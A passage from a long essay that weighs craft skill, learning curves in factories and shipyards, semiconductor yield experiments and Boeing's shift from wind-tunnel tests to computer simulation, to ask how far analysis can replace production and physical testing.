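Cotton mills had been spreading for two decades by the 1790s, so industry may have attracted the mechanics. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained from London that the cotton trade "has deprived this place of many of the best Clock Makers". Counting men by county of birth removes the effect of adults who moved, but not the effect of boys who grew up near a new mill and trained as mechanics because it was hiring.

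Another weakness of the census is that it records what men did in 1851, not what they had trained to do. Only mechanics and toolmakers were good predictors of textile employment, while watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths, whose trades were older than the mills, predicted little of it. Kelly and colleagues reply that such workers adapted quickly, and that a man who had learned from a watch-tool maker might be building machines by 1851. That is plausible, but it means that who counted as a mechanic depended partly on where industry already was.

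The researchers tried to solve the problem with an instrument, a factor that should affect textile employment only through skill. They chose the fee that families paid to apprentice a boy to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. Fees were low where many masters competed for boys, and counties with low fees later had more mechanics. When the researchers used only the part of skill that fees predicted, the elasticity rose from 2.1 to 3.2, but the standard error rose to about 1.2.

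*The Last Crusade*, a review on the Progress Forum website, doubts that the fees solve the problem, because they reflect the number of masters, and whatever brought in textiles may have brought in masters too. The review cites the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, who argue that overseas trade, especially in slaves and cotton, drove industry and created the demand for artisans. Lancashire had both a famous watch industry and a major Atlantic port, Liverpool, so it is hard to separate the effects of craft skills and overseas trade by comparing counties.

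There is also direct evidence that machines increased skill. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* reports that places with more steam engines per person had larger shares of engineers, wrights and machine makers. It argues that the engines were the cause, using differences in the underlying coal-bearing rock, which long predates them. But coal had supported skilled metalworking for centuries before steam, so the rock may also have affected skill that way.

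Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2021), in *The Wheels of Change*, studied wrights, the highly skilled carpenters who designed, built and maintained water-powered machinery. They compared the watermills recorded in the Domesday Book of 1086 with tax records of apprentices between 1710 and 1750. Each additional mill per 10,000 people in 1086 was associated with 0.14 more wrights' apprentices per 10,000 people in the later period. Districts with many medieval mills also had more textile and iron making on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, and Mokyr and his colleagues estimate that wrights account for 30% to 70% of that link.

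Fast streams might explain both the mills and the later industry, but few of the mills abandoned after the Black Death came back, so a good site was not enough. Worsted, a cloth made from combed wool, provides a second test. Most woollen cloth needed a water-driven mill to pound and thicken it, but worsted did not, and in the early eighteenth century its makers had not settled near the old mills. After 1750, when they began to use complicated machines, they moved to the districts with old mills. Some of the new machines ran on water, so the makers may have moved partly for the streams. Still, their move is good evidence that skill was in place before the industry that used it.

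### Inventing machines and making them work

Both studies measure where industry was, and therefore where people adopted machines. The wrights study stops in 1750, before most of the famous inventions, and states that it does not directly explain where the Industrial Revolution happened. Invention also clustered in some of the same places. Kelly and colleagues cite a list of 35 major inventions between 1751 and 1800, of which 19 came from Birmingham, Manchester or Yorkshire and 8 from London. But 35 is a small sample, and a place with more industry would probably have produced more inventions anyway.

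Meisenzahl and Mokyr look more directly at the work of improving technology. They collected information on the careers of 759 mechanics, engineers and other technicians born between 1660 and 1830. They distinguish inventors from "tweakers", who improved and debugged existing inventions, and "implementers", who built, installed and maintained them. Many people did more than one of these jobs. Samuel Crompton spent at least six years developing the mule, a spinning machine that began as a small wooden device with 20 to 30 spindles. Henry Stones, a mechanic, rebuilt it in iron, and after others had adapted it to water power, it could drive 400 spindles.

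Improving an invention could take as long as inventing it. Henry Cort patented a new way to make wrought iron in 1783 and 1784, but customers did not want the iron until the early 1790s, after the ironmaster Richard Crawshay had spent years experimenting with the process at his works. The slow part was full-scale testing by people who knew how to run a furnace.

Among the people in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample whose training is known, two-thirds had served an apprenticeship and about a quarter had been to university. Forty per cent of the whole sample never took out a patent. These figures show that practical training was the usual route into technical work, but not that it was scarce or that progress would have slowed without it. The sample has no French or German mechanics to compare with the British ones. It also leaves out most implementers, because it includes only people who made at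 least a small improvement and left some record. Meisenzahl and Mokyr acknowledge that they can see only a small part of the skilled workforce.

France provides a rough comparison. Around 1750, Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest, which holds the cutting tool steady, some forty years before similar lathes appeared in Britain and America. The French did not develop it further. Britain was also the first to make practical use of several French inventions, including chlorine bleaching and the paper-making machine. A lack of mechanics in France may well explain this, although the two countries also differed in their markets, laws and politics.

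### Were workers scarce, or what they knew?

Britain had enough ordinary workers but few skilled mechanics. Wages were low in the counties that industrialised, which suggests that ordinary workers were easy to find there. Working back from the 1851 census, Mokyr estimates that England and Wales had only around 8,000 mechanics and toolmakers early in the nineteenth century.

Much of what these craftsmen knew was tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully write down. Makers in Sheffield soon copied Benjamin Huntsman's method of melting steel in clay crucibles. The French government paid for repeated attempts to copy it, but French makers still could not produce steel of consistent quality. They lacked the Sheffield furnace workers' judgement of heat and coal, which varied from one coalfield to the next. Apprentices took years to develop this judgement, but robots might acquire it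 much faster if one could copy what another had learned.

Tacit knowledge is a form of intelligence, so one could say that the Industrial Revolution was short of intelligence, though of a kind that people don't get by thinking harder. The leading theorists of machinery in the late eighteenth century were French, and a French textbook of 1790 had a better chapter on steam engines than anything in English. For at least several decades, their theory did not make up for the lack of practical skill.

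Design eventually replaced much of the craftsmen's skill, though this took generations and many of the designers were craftsmen themselves. With Wilkinson's machine, an ironmaster could bore a better cylinder than any craftsman could make by hand. Only very skilled workers could make the rollers and spindles for early spinning machines until British toolmakers built machines that produced identical parts. Mokyr argues that as technical knowledge moved into books and came to depend more on science, other countries caught up, and Britain lost its lead in the last third of the nineteenth century.

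### The supply of apprentices

Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the chief source of technical skill in Britain at this time. Meisenzahl and Mokyr report that the relative fees families paid for training in skilled trades did not rise in the long run between 1710 and 1772, and Mokyr finds no rise in the extra pay for skill during the Industrial Revolution. Both should have risen if mechanics had been the binding bottleneck for decades. Mokyr concludes that the supply of skilled workers grew readily when demand did, partly because British guilds were too weak to restrict it.

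Shortages still hurt in the short run, because training took years. In 1791 Boulton begged Rennie to lend him a man for nine days, and Rennie had nobody to spare. The shortage lasted longer abroad. Highly skilled workers earned considerably more in France than in England, and British artisans went there to work even though they could not legally emigrate until 1824. In 1825 a witness told Parliament that 15,000 to 20,000 English workers were in France, a figure modern historians think is somewhat too high.

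A shortage of skilled craftsmen therefore seems to have limited the Continent more than Britain. This fits Mokyr's view that skill gave Britain its lead, but it also means that a country could relieve the shortage within a generation or so by training enough people.

### The professional engineer

Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, gives more of the credit to people who specialised in design. Before 1760 hardly any British patents went to men who called themselves engineers. Their share reached about 10% by the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20% by the 1840s and nearly 30% by the 1860s. Up to 1849, engineers averaged 2.1 patents each, compared with 1.5 for all inventors. They also worked on a wider range of technologies and more often paid to renew their patents. Watchmakers, millwrights and instrument makers took out few patents by comparison.

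However, patents are a poor way to compare engineers with craftsmen. In Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample, 65% of instrument makers never took out a patent. Craftsmen could make many small improvements that would never appear in Hanlon's data.

"Engineer" may also have been a name that successful inventors gave themselves. Joseph Bramah, the lock maker, appears in the patent records first as a cabinet maker, then as an engine maker, and only from 1795 as an engineer. Hanlon followed people like him and found that they took out about 0.25 more patents a year once they used the title, compared with an average of 0.32 for the inventors he followed. But they could enter the data as engineers only by patenting something, which inflates the figure. Excluding the year they changed title, the gain is about 0.07. Vicky Fouka, in comments also headed *The Rise of the Engineer*, asks whether inventors took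 the title after they had become more productive, and what evidence there is that engineers caused economic growth.

Hanlon compares Britain with France and finds that engineers were more productive than other patent holders in both countries, but only Britain produced them in large numbers. In France, their numbers did not take off before the middle of the century, and many of them were British. The comparison doesn't show whether engineers caused Britain's growth or whether growth created work for them.

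Even if Hanlon is right, engineers did not make craftsmen unnecessary. Henry Robinson Palmer, an engineer himself, described the engineer in 1818 as "a mediator between the Philosopher and the working Mechanic". Watt had trained as an instrument maker and Rennie as a millwright. Hanlon's model of growth, as Fouka summarises it, assumes a supply of craftsmen who can build what the engineers design.

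## Learning curves in factories and shipyards

The craftsmen who improved Britain's early machines left few figures on how fast the improvements came. Twentieth-century factories kept much better records, and in many of them unit costs fell steadily as cumulative output rose. Theodore Wright described this pattern for American aeroplanes in 1936, and researchers have since found it in ships, chemicals, memory chips and many other goods. If production itself causes the fall in cost, better designers can do little to speed it up, because manufacturers have to make the goods first.

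### The formula

The National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992) gives the usual form of the learning curve, which is close to Wright's:

cost = a × Q^(-b).

Here Q is cumulative output (all the units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). Wright's aeroplanes became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, so b was about 0.32.

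If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20%, a product that starts at $1,000 costs $800 after one doubling, $640 after two and $107 after ten. A tenfold fall takes 10.3 doublings, which multiply cumulative output by about 1,300. A factory that has made 100 units and keeps making 100 a year would need more than 1,200 years to reach that total. The same fall takes 75 years if cumulative output grows by 10% a year, and 21 years if it grows by 40%.

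The formula has no term for the quality of the designers. Taken literally, it makes physical production the bottleneck, and a company with a thousand times the engineering talent would still have to wait for its cumulative output to double.

Practice explains some of the fall. Psychologists have timed people doing repetitive tasks, such as rolling cigars, and found that the time falls as a power of the number of repetitions, as in Wright's formula. But a factory's managers also buy machines, change methods and hire engineers while its workers practise.

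### Cheaper goods sell more

A product's cost can fall as cumulative output rises even if nobody learns anything from production. Suppose the cost falls 5% a year because other industries supply better materials, the price falls equally fast, and each 1% off the price raises sales by 2%. Sales and cumulative output then both grow by about 10% a year. Cumulative output doubles roughly every seven years, and in that time the cost falls by about 30%. An economist who plotted cost against cumulative output would find a learning curve of 30% per doubling, although production had caused none of the fall.

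Economists call this reverse causation, because the low cost causes the high output. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain it with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. The usual remedy is to include a time trend in the regression, to account for everything that lowers cost regardless of cumulative output. They say this often fails, because when production grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of cumulative output is almost a straight line through time, and the regression can't separate the effect of experience from the trend. In a 2006 study of renewable energy, the estimated effect of experience dropped sharply once the researcher included a time trend.

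To learn more, researchers need either a product whose output changed for reasons unrelated to its cost, or good measurements of what else changed in the factory.

### Steelworks that improved without new furnaces

At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year between 1935 and 1950, or about 35% in total, although the owners made no major investment. Hendel and Spiegel (2014), in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*, describe the long debate over why. The economist Kenneth Arrow used Horndal in 1962 as evidence that people learn from experience. Mats Genberg, who studied the steelworks thirty years later, credited minor alterations to the equipment, changes in organisation and harder work.

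Productivity at a textile mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, also rose between 1835 and 1856 without much investment. Different economists have credited learning, better relations between managers and workers, or a switch to more experienced workers.

The evidence from Horndal makes it unlikely that large new machines caused the gains, but it leaves most other explanations open. Cumulative output rose every year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that was gradually improving.

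Hendel and Spiegel had far more detailed data from a modern steel mill, which melted scrap in an electric furnace and cast it into bars called billets. Its daily output rose from 321 tons to 613 between 1997 and 2008. The furnace stayed the same size, staff turnover was very low, and the mill ran round the clock throughout. Hendel and Spiegel attribute about 15% of the increase to investment and 18% to a bonus scheme, which leaves two-thirds unexplained.

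The managers attributed the rest to trial and error. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but can damage the furnace lining. A thicker lining lasts for more melts but leaves less room for scrap. More scrap in each melt gives more steel but may break the electrodes. The best compromise differs even between mills with the same equipment, so the managers could not simply copy another mill's settings. One early experiment to improve how scrap went into the furnace ended in an accident.

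Hendel and Spiegel then checked whether cumulative output predicted the mill's performance better than a steady trend did. It did not, and they conclude that the mill learned by actively experimenting rather than automatically as it produced more. Their check is weak because the margin of error is wide enough to include an ordinary learning curve. The experiments also took place on a working furnace, so although a cleverer manager might have needed fewer of them, each would still have required melting steel.

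### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of a standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, and the labour needed to build each one fell steeply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and by the yards as organisations. Falling costs probably did little to increase production, since the government needed ships whether or not they became cheaper. But the yards were also acquiring equipment at the time, and early researchers had poor figures for it, which made it hard to separate the effect of equipment from that of learning.

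Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found contemporary records of investment and ship quality in the National Archives. The estimated rate of learning depended heavily on the figures for capital. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson's work implies that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. The yards also gained some of their speed by letting quality fall. Hendel and Spiegel note that the ships fractured more often as labour productivity and building speed rose.

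Thompson's findings weaken the case for learning from production, but they give little support to the idea that analysis could have replaced it, because shipyard equipment is physical too and people had to make and install it. Management may have mattered more than either learning from production or equipment. A 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding found that the rate of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard.

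### War production as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues applied the same idea to hundreds of military products. They treated the war as a natural experiment, in which outside events changed one factor much as an experimenter might. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required. In March 1942 the War Production Board made speed of delivery its first criterion for placing contracts and dropped price from the list.

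Orders fell as well as rose, which helps to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Ford's monthly output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. An earlier study of Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle, however, found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, so the pressure to produce may sometimes have mattered more than accumulated experience.

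The researchers assembled three data sets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with each product's own cumulative output and how much with a common time trend. Their estimates, converted into the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output, are as follows.

| Data | Fall per doubling, ignoring the trend | Fall per doubling, allowing for the trend | Share of the total fall due to the trend |
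|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the trend contributed about equally, and the published 2022 version keeps that conclusion. The result is firmest for labour. In the contract prices, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the trend is included, and it disappears if each branch is allowed its own trend. Experience and time were still correlated in all three data sets, with coefficients between 0.59 and 0.86. The researchers also had to estimate how many units each industry had made before the war. They tried other estimates and found that only implausible ones raised the trend's share above about 70%.

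Wartime contracts were unusual, so evidence from them may not fully apply elsewhere. The government renegotiated prices afterwards, typically leaving the maker a profit of 5% to 13%, which gave firms little reason to cut costs. A firm that did well might still expect more orders, which would bring back some reverse causation, although most firms were already working close to capacity.

An equal split between experience and time does not show that production and thought contributed equally. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, and they acknowledge that experience may be a proxy for research or for anything else that grew with production. The time trend is just as mixed, because it includes ideas borrowed from other industries, which may have learned them by producing.

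Research and production can also depend on each other. A 2000 study of the chemical industry, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that costs followed cumulative output most closely for products on which the company had run special research projects. Its explanation is that making more of a product raises the return on research into making it cheaply. High output can therefore lower costs by making it worthwhile to pay engineers, even if the workers on the line learn nothing.

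### Engineers and yields in chip factories

Chip makers cut costs largely by raising the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Most of a chip factory's costs are fixed, so doubling the yield roughly halves the cost of a working chip. Yields are usually very low when a new manufacturing process starts, and they rise as engineers find and fix the faults.

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields, not simply from making more chips. They also found that a new process disrupted learning on existing ones, because debugging it took scarce engineers away from them. The existing lines presumably kept producing chips and accumulating experience, but they improved less with fewer engineers studying the results. This is good evidence that engineers' time was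 a bottleneck, at least while a factory was introducing a new process.

The engineers could not do this work by analysis alone. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, explain that making a chip takes more than a hundred main steps, many of which depend on "art and know-how rather than science". A change in one step can disrupt others, so a new process requires extensive experimentation.

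Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined how much engineers learned from these experiments. Chip makers process wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips, in batches of 25 or 50. To test a change, an engineer treats half the wafers in a batch the usual way and half the new way, then compares their yields. After the first year, most successful changes raise the yield by only 0.5% to 3%. Yields vary far more than that between wafers that supposedly had identical treatment.

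Bohn used production records from five factories to simulate such experiments. If a change truly raised the yield by 3%, an engineer who tested it on one batch would typically have had about a one-in-three chance of rejecting it. For a 1% improvement, the test was little better than a coin toss. To have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement that small, the engineer would have needed between 41 and 630 batches, depending on the factory. At 20 batches a week, Bohn's example, even 148 batches would take more than seven weeks of production.

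Two of the factories made the same product by the same process. One, about eighteen months into production, would have needed 148 batches to detect the 1% improvement. The other had not yet qualified for full production but would have needed only 50, because its yields varied about half as much from wafer to wafer. The number of batches required rises roughly with the square of that variation, so a factory that makes its process steadier can detect the same improvement with far fewer batches.

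### How much of the curve needs production

Bohn's comparison suggests that the number of units a manufacturer must make to learn something depends on how well it runs the process and designs the experiments, whereas the formula implies that the number is fixed. Thought can improve both the running of the process and the design of the experiments.

Workers can also learn from another group's experience. Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* describes a study of a car plant by the economists Levitt, List and Syverson. Eight weeks after the first shift started work, average defects per car had fallen by more than 80%. General technical progress cannot explain so large a fall in two months, and reverse causation could hardly work so quickly. A second shift began seven weeks after the first. Its workers had only watched the first shift for a week, but they did not start with the same high defect rate.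 The plant did not have to repeat its early mistakes with every new worker. Factories that share what they learn might avoid repeating some mistakes in the same way.

None of these studies measures how much of the fall in cost could have come from analysis alone, without production. In the wartime data, between 40% and 67% of the fall was associated with a product's own cumulative output. Some of that was probably due to new equipment, as in the shipyards, and some to engineering work, as in the chip factories. Making large numbers of units was therefore probably necessary for less than half of the fall in most of these industries, but this is a rough judgement.

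Cumulative output would matter a great deal even if it accounted for only half of the fall in cost. Suppose it accounts for half of the $1,000 product's tenfold fall, measured in logarithms, and analysis could supply the rest. Without further production, the cost would fall to $316 instead of $100.

Manufacturers can learn before doing by running some of their experiments in a development plant before full production starts. But Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learn there applies only to that plant and doesn't carry over when a factory takes over the process. Companies did better when the development plant was close to the factory and had the same equipment.

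Learning curves are also better evidence about making an existing product cheaply than about inventing a new one. Most of the wartime factories mass-produced fixed designs. A 2014 study that Lafond and colleagues cite found that technologies improve significantly before anyone sells them, when there is little or no production to learn from. At that stage, engineers depend on prototypes, laboratory tests and calculation.

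## What happened when computer simulation replaced physical tests

Since the 1970s, aircraft makers have moved much of their testing from wind tunnels to computers. Boeing reports that it tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which entered service in 1982, and 11 for the 787, which entered service in 2011. The 787 still took more than three years longer than the 767 to reach customers, which suggests that wind-tunnel tests of wings were not the bottleneck.

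### Calculating the flow of air

Computational fluid dynamics predicts how air flows round an object by solving the equations for the air's motion. An engineer divides the space around a digital model of an aircraft into a grid of cells. The program calculates the pressure and speed of the air in each cell, adjusting the values until they satisfy the equations throughout the grid. It then adds up the pressure and friction over the aircraft's surface to find the lift and drag.

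Turbulence is the hardest part to simulate, because its smallest eddies are far smaller than the grid cells that computers can handle. Kraft notes in *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* that doubling the resolution takes 16 times as much computing, because it requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps. Most programs instead use a turbulence model, an approximate formula for the average effect of the eddies, based partly on experiments. Even small errors in the results matter. In *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016) call a 1% difference in the ratio of lift to drag very significant for an airliner.

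Simulation makes designs much easier to change. To test even a slight change in a wing's twist in a wind tunnel, engineers have to make another model wing. Boeing said in a press statement that a model took nearly four months to build and that its staff did much of the work by hand, often to within 0.15 millimetres.

A computer can also search for a better shape by itself. If 100 numbers describe a wing, changing them one at a time to find how each affects drag takes 101 simulations. The adjoint method finds all 100 effects with roughly the computation needed for two simulations, and that amount hardly rises with the number of variables. Engineers usually optimise the wing for several flight conditions together, because a wing optimised for one speed may perform badly at others.

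### From 77 wings to 11

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, then 38, 18 and 11 for the next airliners, and 11 for the 787, according to *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, a set of slides by a Boeing chief engineer (Ball, 2008). Over the same period, the number of simulations rose about 60-fold.

Boeing's press office gave smaller figures for the 767. In its statement on the first tests of the 7E7 (later renamed the 787), a Boeing vice president said the company had tested "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767 and would probably test "no more than a dozen" for the 7E7. In a second statement, Boeing (2004) put the past figure at "as many as 60", and Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7* gave 50 to 60.

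The figures for the 787 agree, since 11 is no more than a dozen. For the 767, "more than 50" is consistent with 77, but "as many as 60" is not. Boeing did not explain how it counted. The press office may have left out minor variants of the same wing or used a rough number. The choice of figures makes little difference, because the fall is 86% by the engineers' count and at least 76% by the first press statement.

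Simulation was probably the main cause of the fall, but Boeing's designers also had 25 more years of experience and test data. Some aircraft in the series, such as the later 737s, were new versions of older models, which limited how far designers could change the wing.

Simulation also took over much of the work of placing engines. An engine close under a wing disturbs the airflow over the wing, and modern engines are so wide that they have to sit very close. Ball (2003), in *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development*, puts the cost of each wind-tunnel configuration at $150,000 and labels two later engine installations on the 777 "CFD only". Since 2004, the 737 has had small fins on its nose to quieten the cockpit, which Boeing put into service without any aerodynamic tests. Engineers designed the fins by simulation and measured only the noise in flight.

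Engineers still tested one shape after another, but they did it in simulation, where a trial that had taken months took hours. The change supports the view that better understanding can replace physical tests, because the programs depend on equations that physicists worked out in the nineteenth century. It is weaker evidence that a clever designer could do without trial and error.

### Why the wind tunnels stayed busy

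Boeing tested fewer wings but still spent a great deal of time in wind tunnels, and expected to use more than 15,000 hours for the 7E7. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, who both worked at Boeing, estimated in 2016 that a new wing with its flaps and controls still needed about a year of round-the-clock testing. Kraft, of a US Air Force test centre, reported in 2010 that average tunnel hours for new commercial and military aircraft had risen over 30 years, even though the tunnels had become at least four times as efficient.

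Simulation is accurate when air flows smoothly along the wing, as it does in cruising flight. It is much less reliable when the air separates from the surface and breaks into large eddies. This happens when the flaps are extended for maximum lift at landing. It also happens at the edge of the aircraft's safe speed range, where the separated air shakes the wing, which is called buffet. For some wings, programs give several stable answers for the same flight condition, depending on where the calculation starts. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan think some of these answers are products of the numerical method and would never occur in air. They also say unlimited computing power would not solve the problem.

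Simulating enough conditions is also difficult. An aircraft's control system needs data for every combination of speed, angle and control setting. Kraft estimates that a military aircraft needs about 2.5 million data points, which would have taken 100 to 1,200 years to compute with the tools of 2010. A wind tunnel costs more than simulation for the first data point because it is expensive to set up, but each further point is cheaper. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan think the tunnel becomes the cheaper option once engineers need hundreds of conditions.

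Better test design could reduce these numbers. Engineers traditionally fill in the table one factor at a time, much as Dyson changed one part at a time. Kraft describes a method that simulates a single complicated manoeuvre passing through many conditions, then calculates the effect of each factor. He also reports that aircraft companies never use a large fraction of their tunnel data and keep it as a "security blanket" in case something goes wrong. Some of the demand for testing therefore comes from caution and habit.

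Regulators require some tests as well. Ball (2009), in *Recent Applications of CFD to the Design of Boeing Commercial Transports*, explains that American rules require flight measurements to validate the calculated loads on an aircraft, unless the maker shows that its methods are reliable. Wind tunnels were therefore still the main source of load data. In Air & Space's *Then & Now*, Mark Jenks, Boeing's head of 787 development, described certification as "analysis supported by test". Boeing broke a full-scale section of the 787's wing structure to check the analysis.

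Simulation can also lead to more wind-tunnel tests. For the 787, engineers computed the shapes of the ice that would form on the wings, made plastic copies and fixed them to a tunnel model to see how the aircraft would handle.

In *GTTC Future of Ground Testing Meta-Analysis of 20 Documents*, Dunn, Micol and colleagues conclude that computers will not replace wind tunnels in the foreseeable future. Their working group belongs to a committee on ground testing, however, and people who run wind tunnels have an interest in finding them indispensable. Boeing's simulation experts agree with the conclusion, which is more convincing because they would gain from the opposite one.

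### Did development get faster?

Boeing's programmes became longer as it tested fewer wings.

| Aircraft | Launch | First flight | First delivery | Launch to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | July 1978 | September 1981 | August 1982 | 4.1 years |
| 777 | October 1990 | June 1994 | May 1995 | 4.6 years |
| 787 | April 2004 | December 2009 | September 2011 | 7.4 years |
| 777X | November 2013 | January 2020 | 2027 (planned) | At least 13 years |

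Simulation is unlikely to have caused the 787's delays. Boeing planned to fly the aircraft for the first time in August 2007 and deliver it in May 2008. The first flight came 28 months late and the first delivery 40 months late, so most of the delay arose before the aircraft had flown. Boeing had problems with supply and coordination. It had asked suppliers around the world to deliver nearly finished sections, but the first ones arrived incomplete. Fasteners were scarce, and a strike in 2008 stopped work for about eight weeks.

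Roughly the last six months of delay before the first flight had a different cause. In 2009 a ground test showed that Boeing had to strengthen the joint between the wing and the fuselage. The computer model had not predicted the problem, so better analysis might have saved that time. But without the physical test, Boeing might have discovered the weakness in flight.

The 787's flight tests and certification then took 20 months, compared with about 10 for the 777. Siemens counts 4,645 hours of test flights, an average of about 774 hours for each of six aircraft, or little more than an hour a day. The rest of the time went on preparing aircraft, analysing results, making repairs and dealing with the regulator. An electrical fire on board also interrupted the flights in late 2010.

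The 777X is an enlarged 777 with new wings and engines. Its low-speed wind-tunnel tests were due to last about five months, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Boeing 777X wind tunnel testing under way* (2013). Problems with the new engine delayed the first flight, but the longest wait came after that flight. Following two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the US regulator examined Boeing's designs much more closely and did not let certification flights begin until July 2024. Cracks in an engine mounting then grounded the test aircraft for months. In October 2025 Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2027. The pandemic had also reduced demand for large airliners, so customers were in less of a hurry.

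Dates alone cannot separate all these causes, partly because certification includes tests as well as paperwork. But none of the long delays came from having too few wing tests. After calculation replaced most of those tests, assembly, suppliers, structural faults and certification determined how long the programme took. Wing tests were such a small part of the programme that, by Amdahl's law, removing them could not have saved much time.

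It could not have saved much money either. Aerospace America gives $1 million as a possible cost for a detailed wind-tunnel model. At that price, the 66 wings Boeing no longer had to make would have cost $66 million. The Seattle Times estimated in 2011 that the 787 had cost Boeing more than $32 billion, including the early aircraft it had built. Kraft calculates that wind tunnels account for about 5% of a fighter's testing budget, and testing for a few per cent of its development budget. Eliminating the tunnels would therefore save only a fraction of one per cent of the development budget.

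Simulation may still have removed a bottleneck from the design stage. In slides on its military work, Boeing (2014) said that making wind tunnel models and waiting for a free tunnel often limited how fast design could go, which was one reason to use simulation early. Boeing also used some of the benefit of simulation to make better aircraft. The 777's wing was faster than earlier ones even though it was 21% thicker, and thicker wings usually have to fly more slowly. The 787 uses about 20% less fuel than earlier aircraft of its size, thanks to better aerodynamics, new engines and lighter materials. The 767's engineers might have needed to test far more than 77 wings to match the 787.

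### Errors found late

Kraft argues that aircraft makers should use simulation to find mistakes earlier, and should worry less about reducing tests. He expresses the time a programme takes as

time = workload / (q × capacity).

Workload is the amount of testing, analysis and other work. Capacity is how much of it the organisation can do in a year, and q is the share of work it does right the first time. Kraft puts q at about 0.25 for most aerospace programmes. If a campaign needs 22,000 hours in wind tunnels that can supply 6,000 hours a year, it would take 3.7 years if all the work were done right the first time, but nearly 15 years with q at 0.25. Raising q to 0.5 would save as much time as doubling the number of tunnels and their staff.

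The figure of 0.25 is a rough estimate, but Kraft gives a good example of what keeps it low. Flight tests of a new military aircraft reveal ten structural faults on average, and repairing them can take a year or more and cost up to $1 billion. One cause is that structural engineers work from pressures measured on an early model while the aerodynamics team keeps refining the shape. The structure of the first aircraft to fly may therefore be designed for an outdated shape.

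Faster simulation would help only if both teams used its results. Kraft thinks simulation has worked best where one organisation controls the whole process, and he names commercial aircraft as a success, so his rework figures may not apply to Boeing's airliners.

Simulation may also have made engineers less experienced. Ball asked his colleagues where "gut feel" comes from when there is less testing. Kraft cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found designers in the 1970s controlled the weight of new aircraft better than those in the 1990s, despite having worse tools. Engineers who began their careers soon after the Second World War worked on 6 to 12 new aircraft, while those starting in 2010 could expect to work on one or two. This lack of new projects may explain the decline better than simulation does.

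### Computer-aided design and the productivity paradox

Computers changed drawing as well as testing. Computer-aided design lets engineers draw parts on a screen and check whether they fit together. Companies hoped that faster designers would make the whole design department more productive, but often they didn't. More generally, firms spent heavily on computers in the 1970s and 1980s with little visible effect on productivity, which economists call the productivity paradox.

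In *Productivity Linkages in Computer-Aided Design*, a chapter in a National Academies book, Harris (1994) looked for the reasons at a large aerospace company. The company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology but had only 300 workstations for about 1,500 designers. The 250 heaviest users spent 27.8 hours a week at a workstation and another 3.5 hours waiting for one. Designers estimated that it took 9.4 months to become proficient, and the software kept changing.

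Other problems were organisational. Before computers, engineers got about half of their information from personal contacts, mostly nearby colleagues. At the workstations they had less contact with colleagues and supervisors, and many supervisors did not know the software well enough to plan the work. Designers also specialised more, so managers had to spend more time coordinating their work. The company also needed programmers, trainers and maintenance staff, whose wages have to be weighed against any gain in output.

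Harris did not measure the productivity of the whole organisation, and he presents these explanations as hypotheses to test. Some of the problems were temporary, since a company can buy more workstations.

A few years later, Boeing removed several of these obstacles on the 777. Glende (1997), in *The Boeing 777*, reports that Boeing had about 2,200 workstations in the Seattle area for the programme's 4,500 engineers. It put designers, production staff and often suppliers and airlines into joint teams, 238 of them at the peak. The teams assembled the whole aircraft on screen, without a physical mock-up. There were 60% to 90% fewer late changes and ill-fitting parts than on the 767.

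Glende, a chief engineer on the 777, projected that digital tools would cut the programme's total cost by 15% to 20%. The saving came from production, while development cost more because Boeing had to create the new tools and methods. Physical testing also increased. Boeing wanted the aircraft to work reliably from the first day, so it ran engines through 3,000 cycles on the ground and put a complete airframe through a simulated flight every four minutes, day and night. Even with the digital tools, the 777 was no quicker to develop than the 767.

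### Car crashes

Car makers had an even better reason to simulate, because each crash test destroys a prototype that may have taken months to build. By the mid-1980s a supercomputer could simulate a whole car hitting a wall in an overnight run. The program divided the body into thousands of small pieces and calculated how each one bent and pushed on its neighbours, a fraction of a second at a time.

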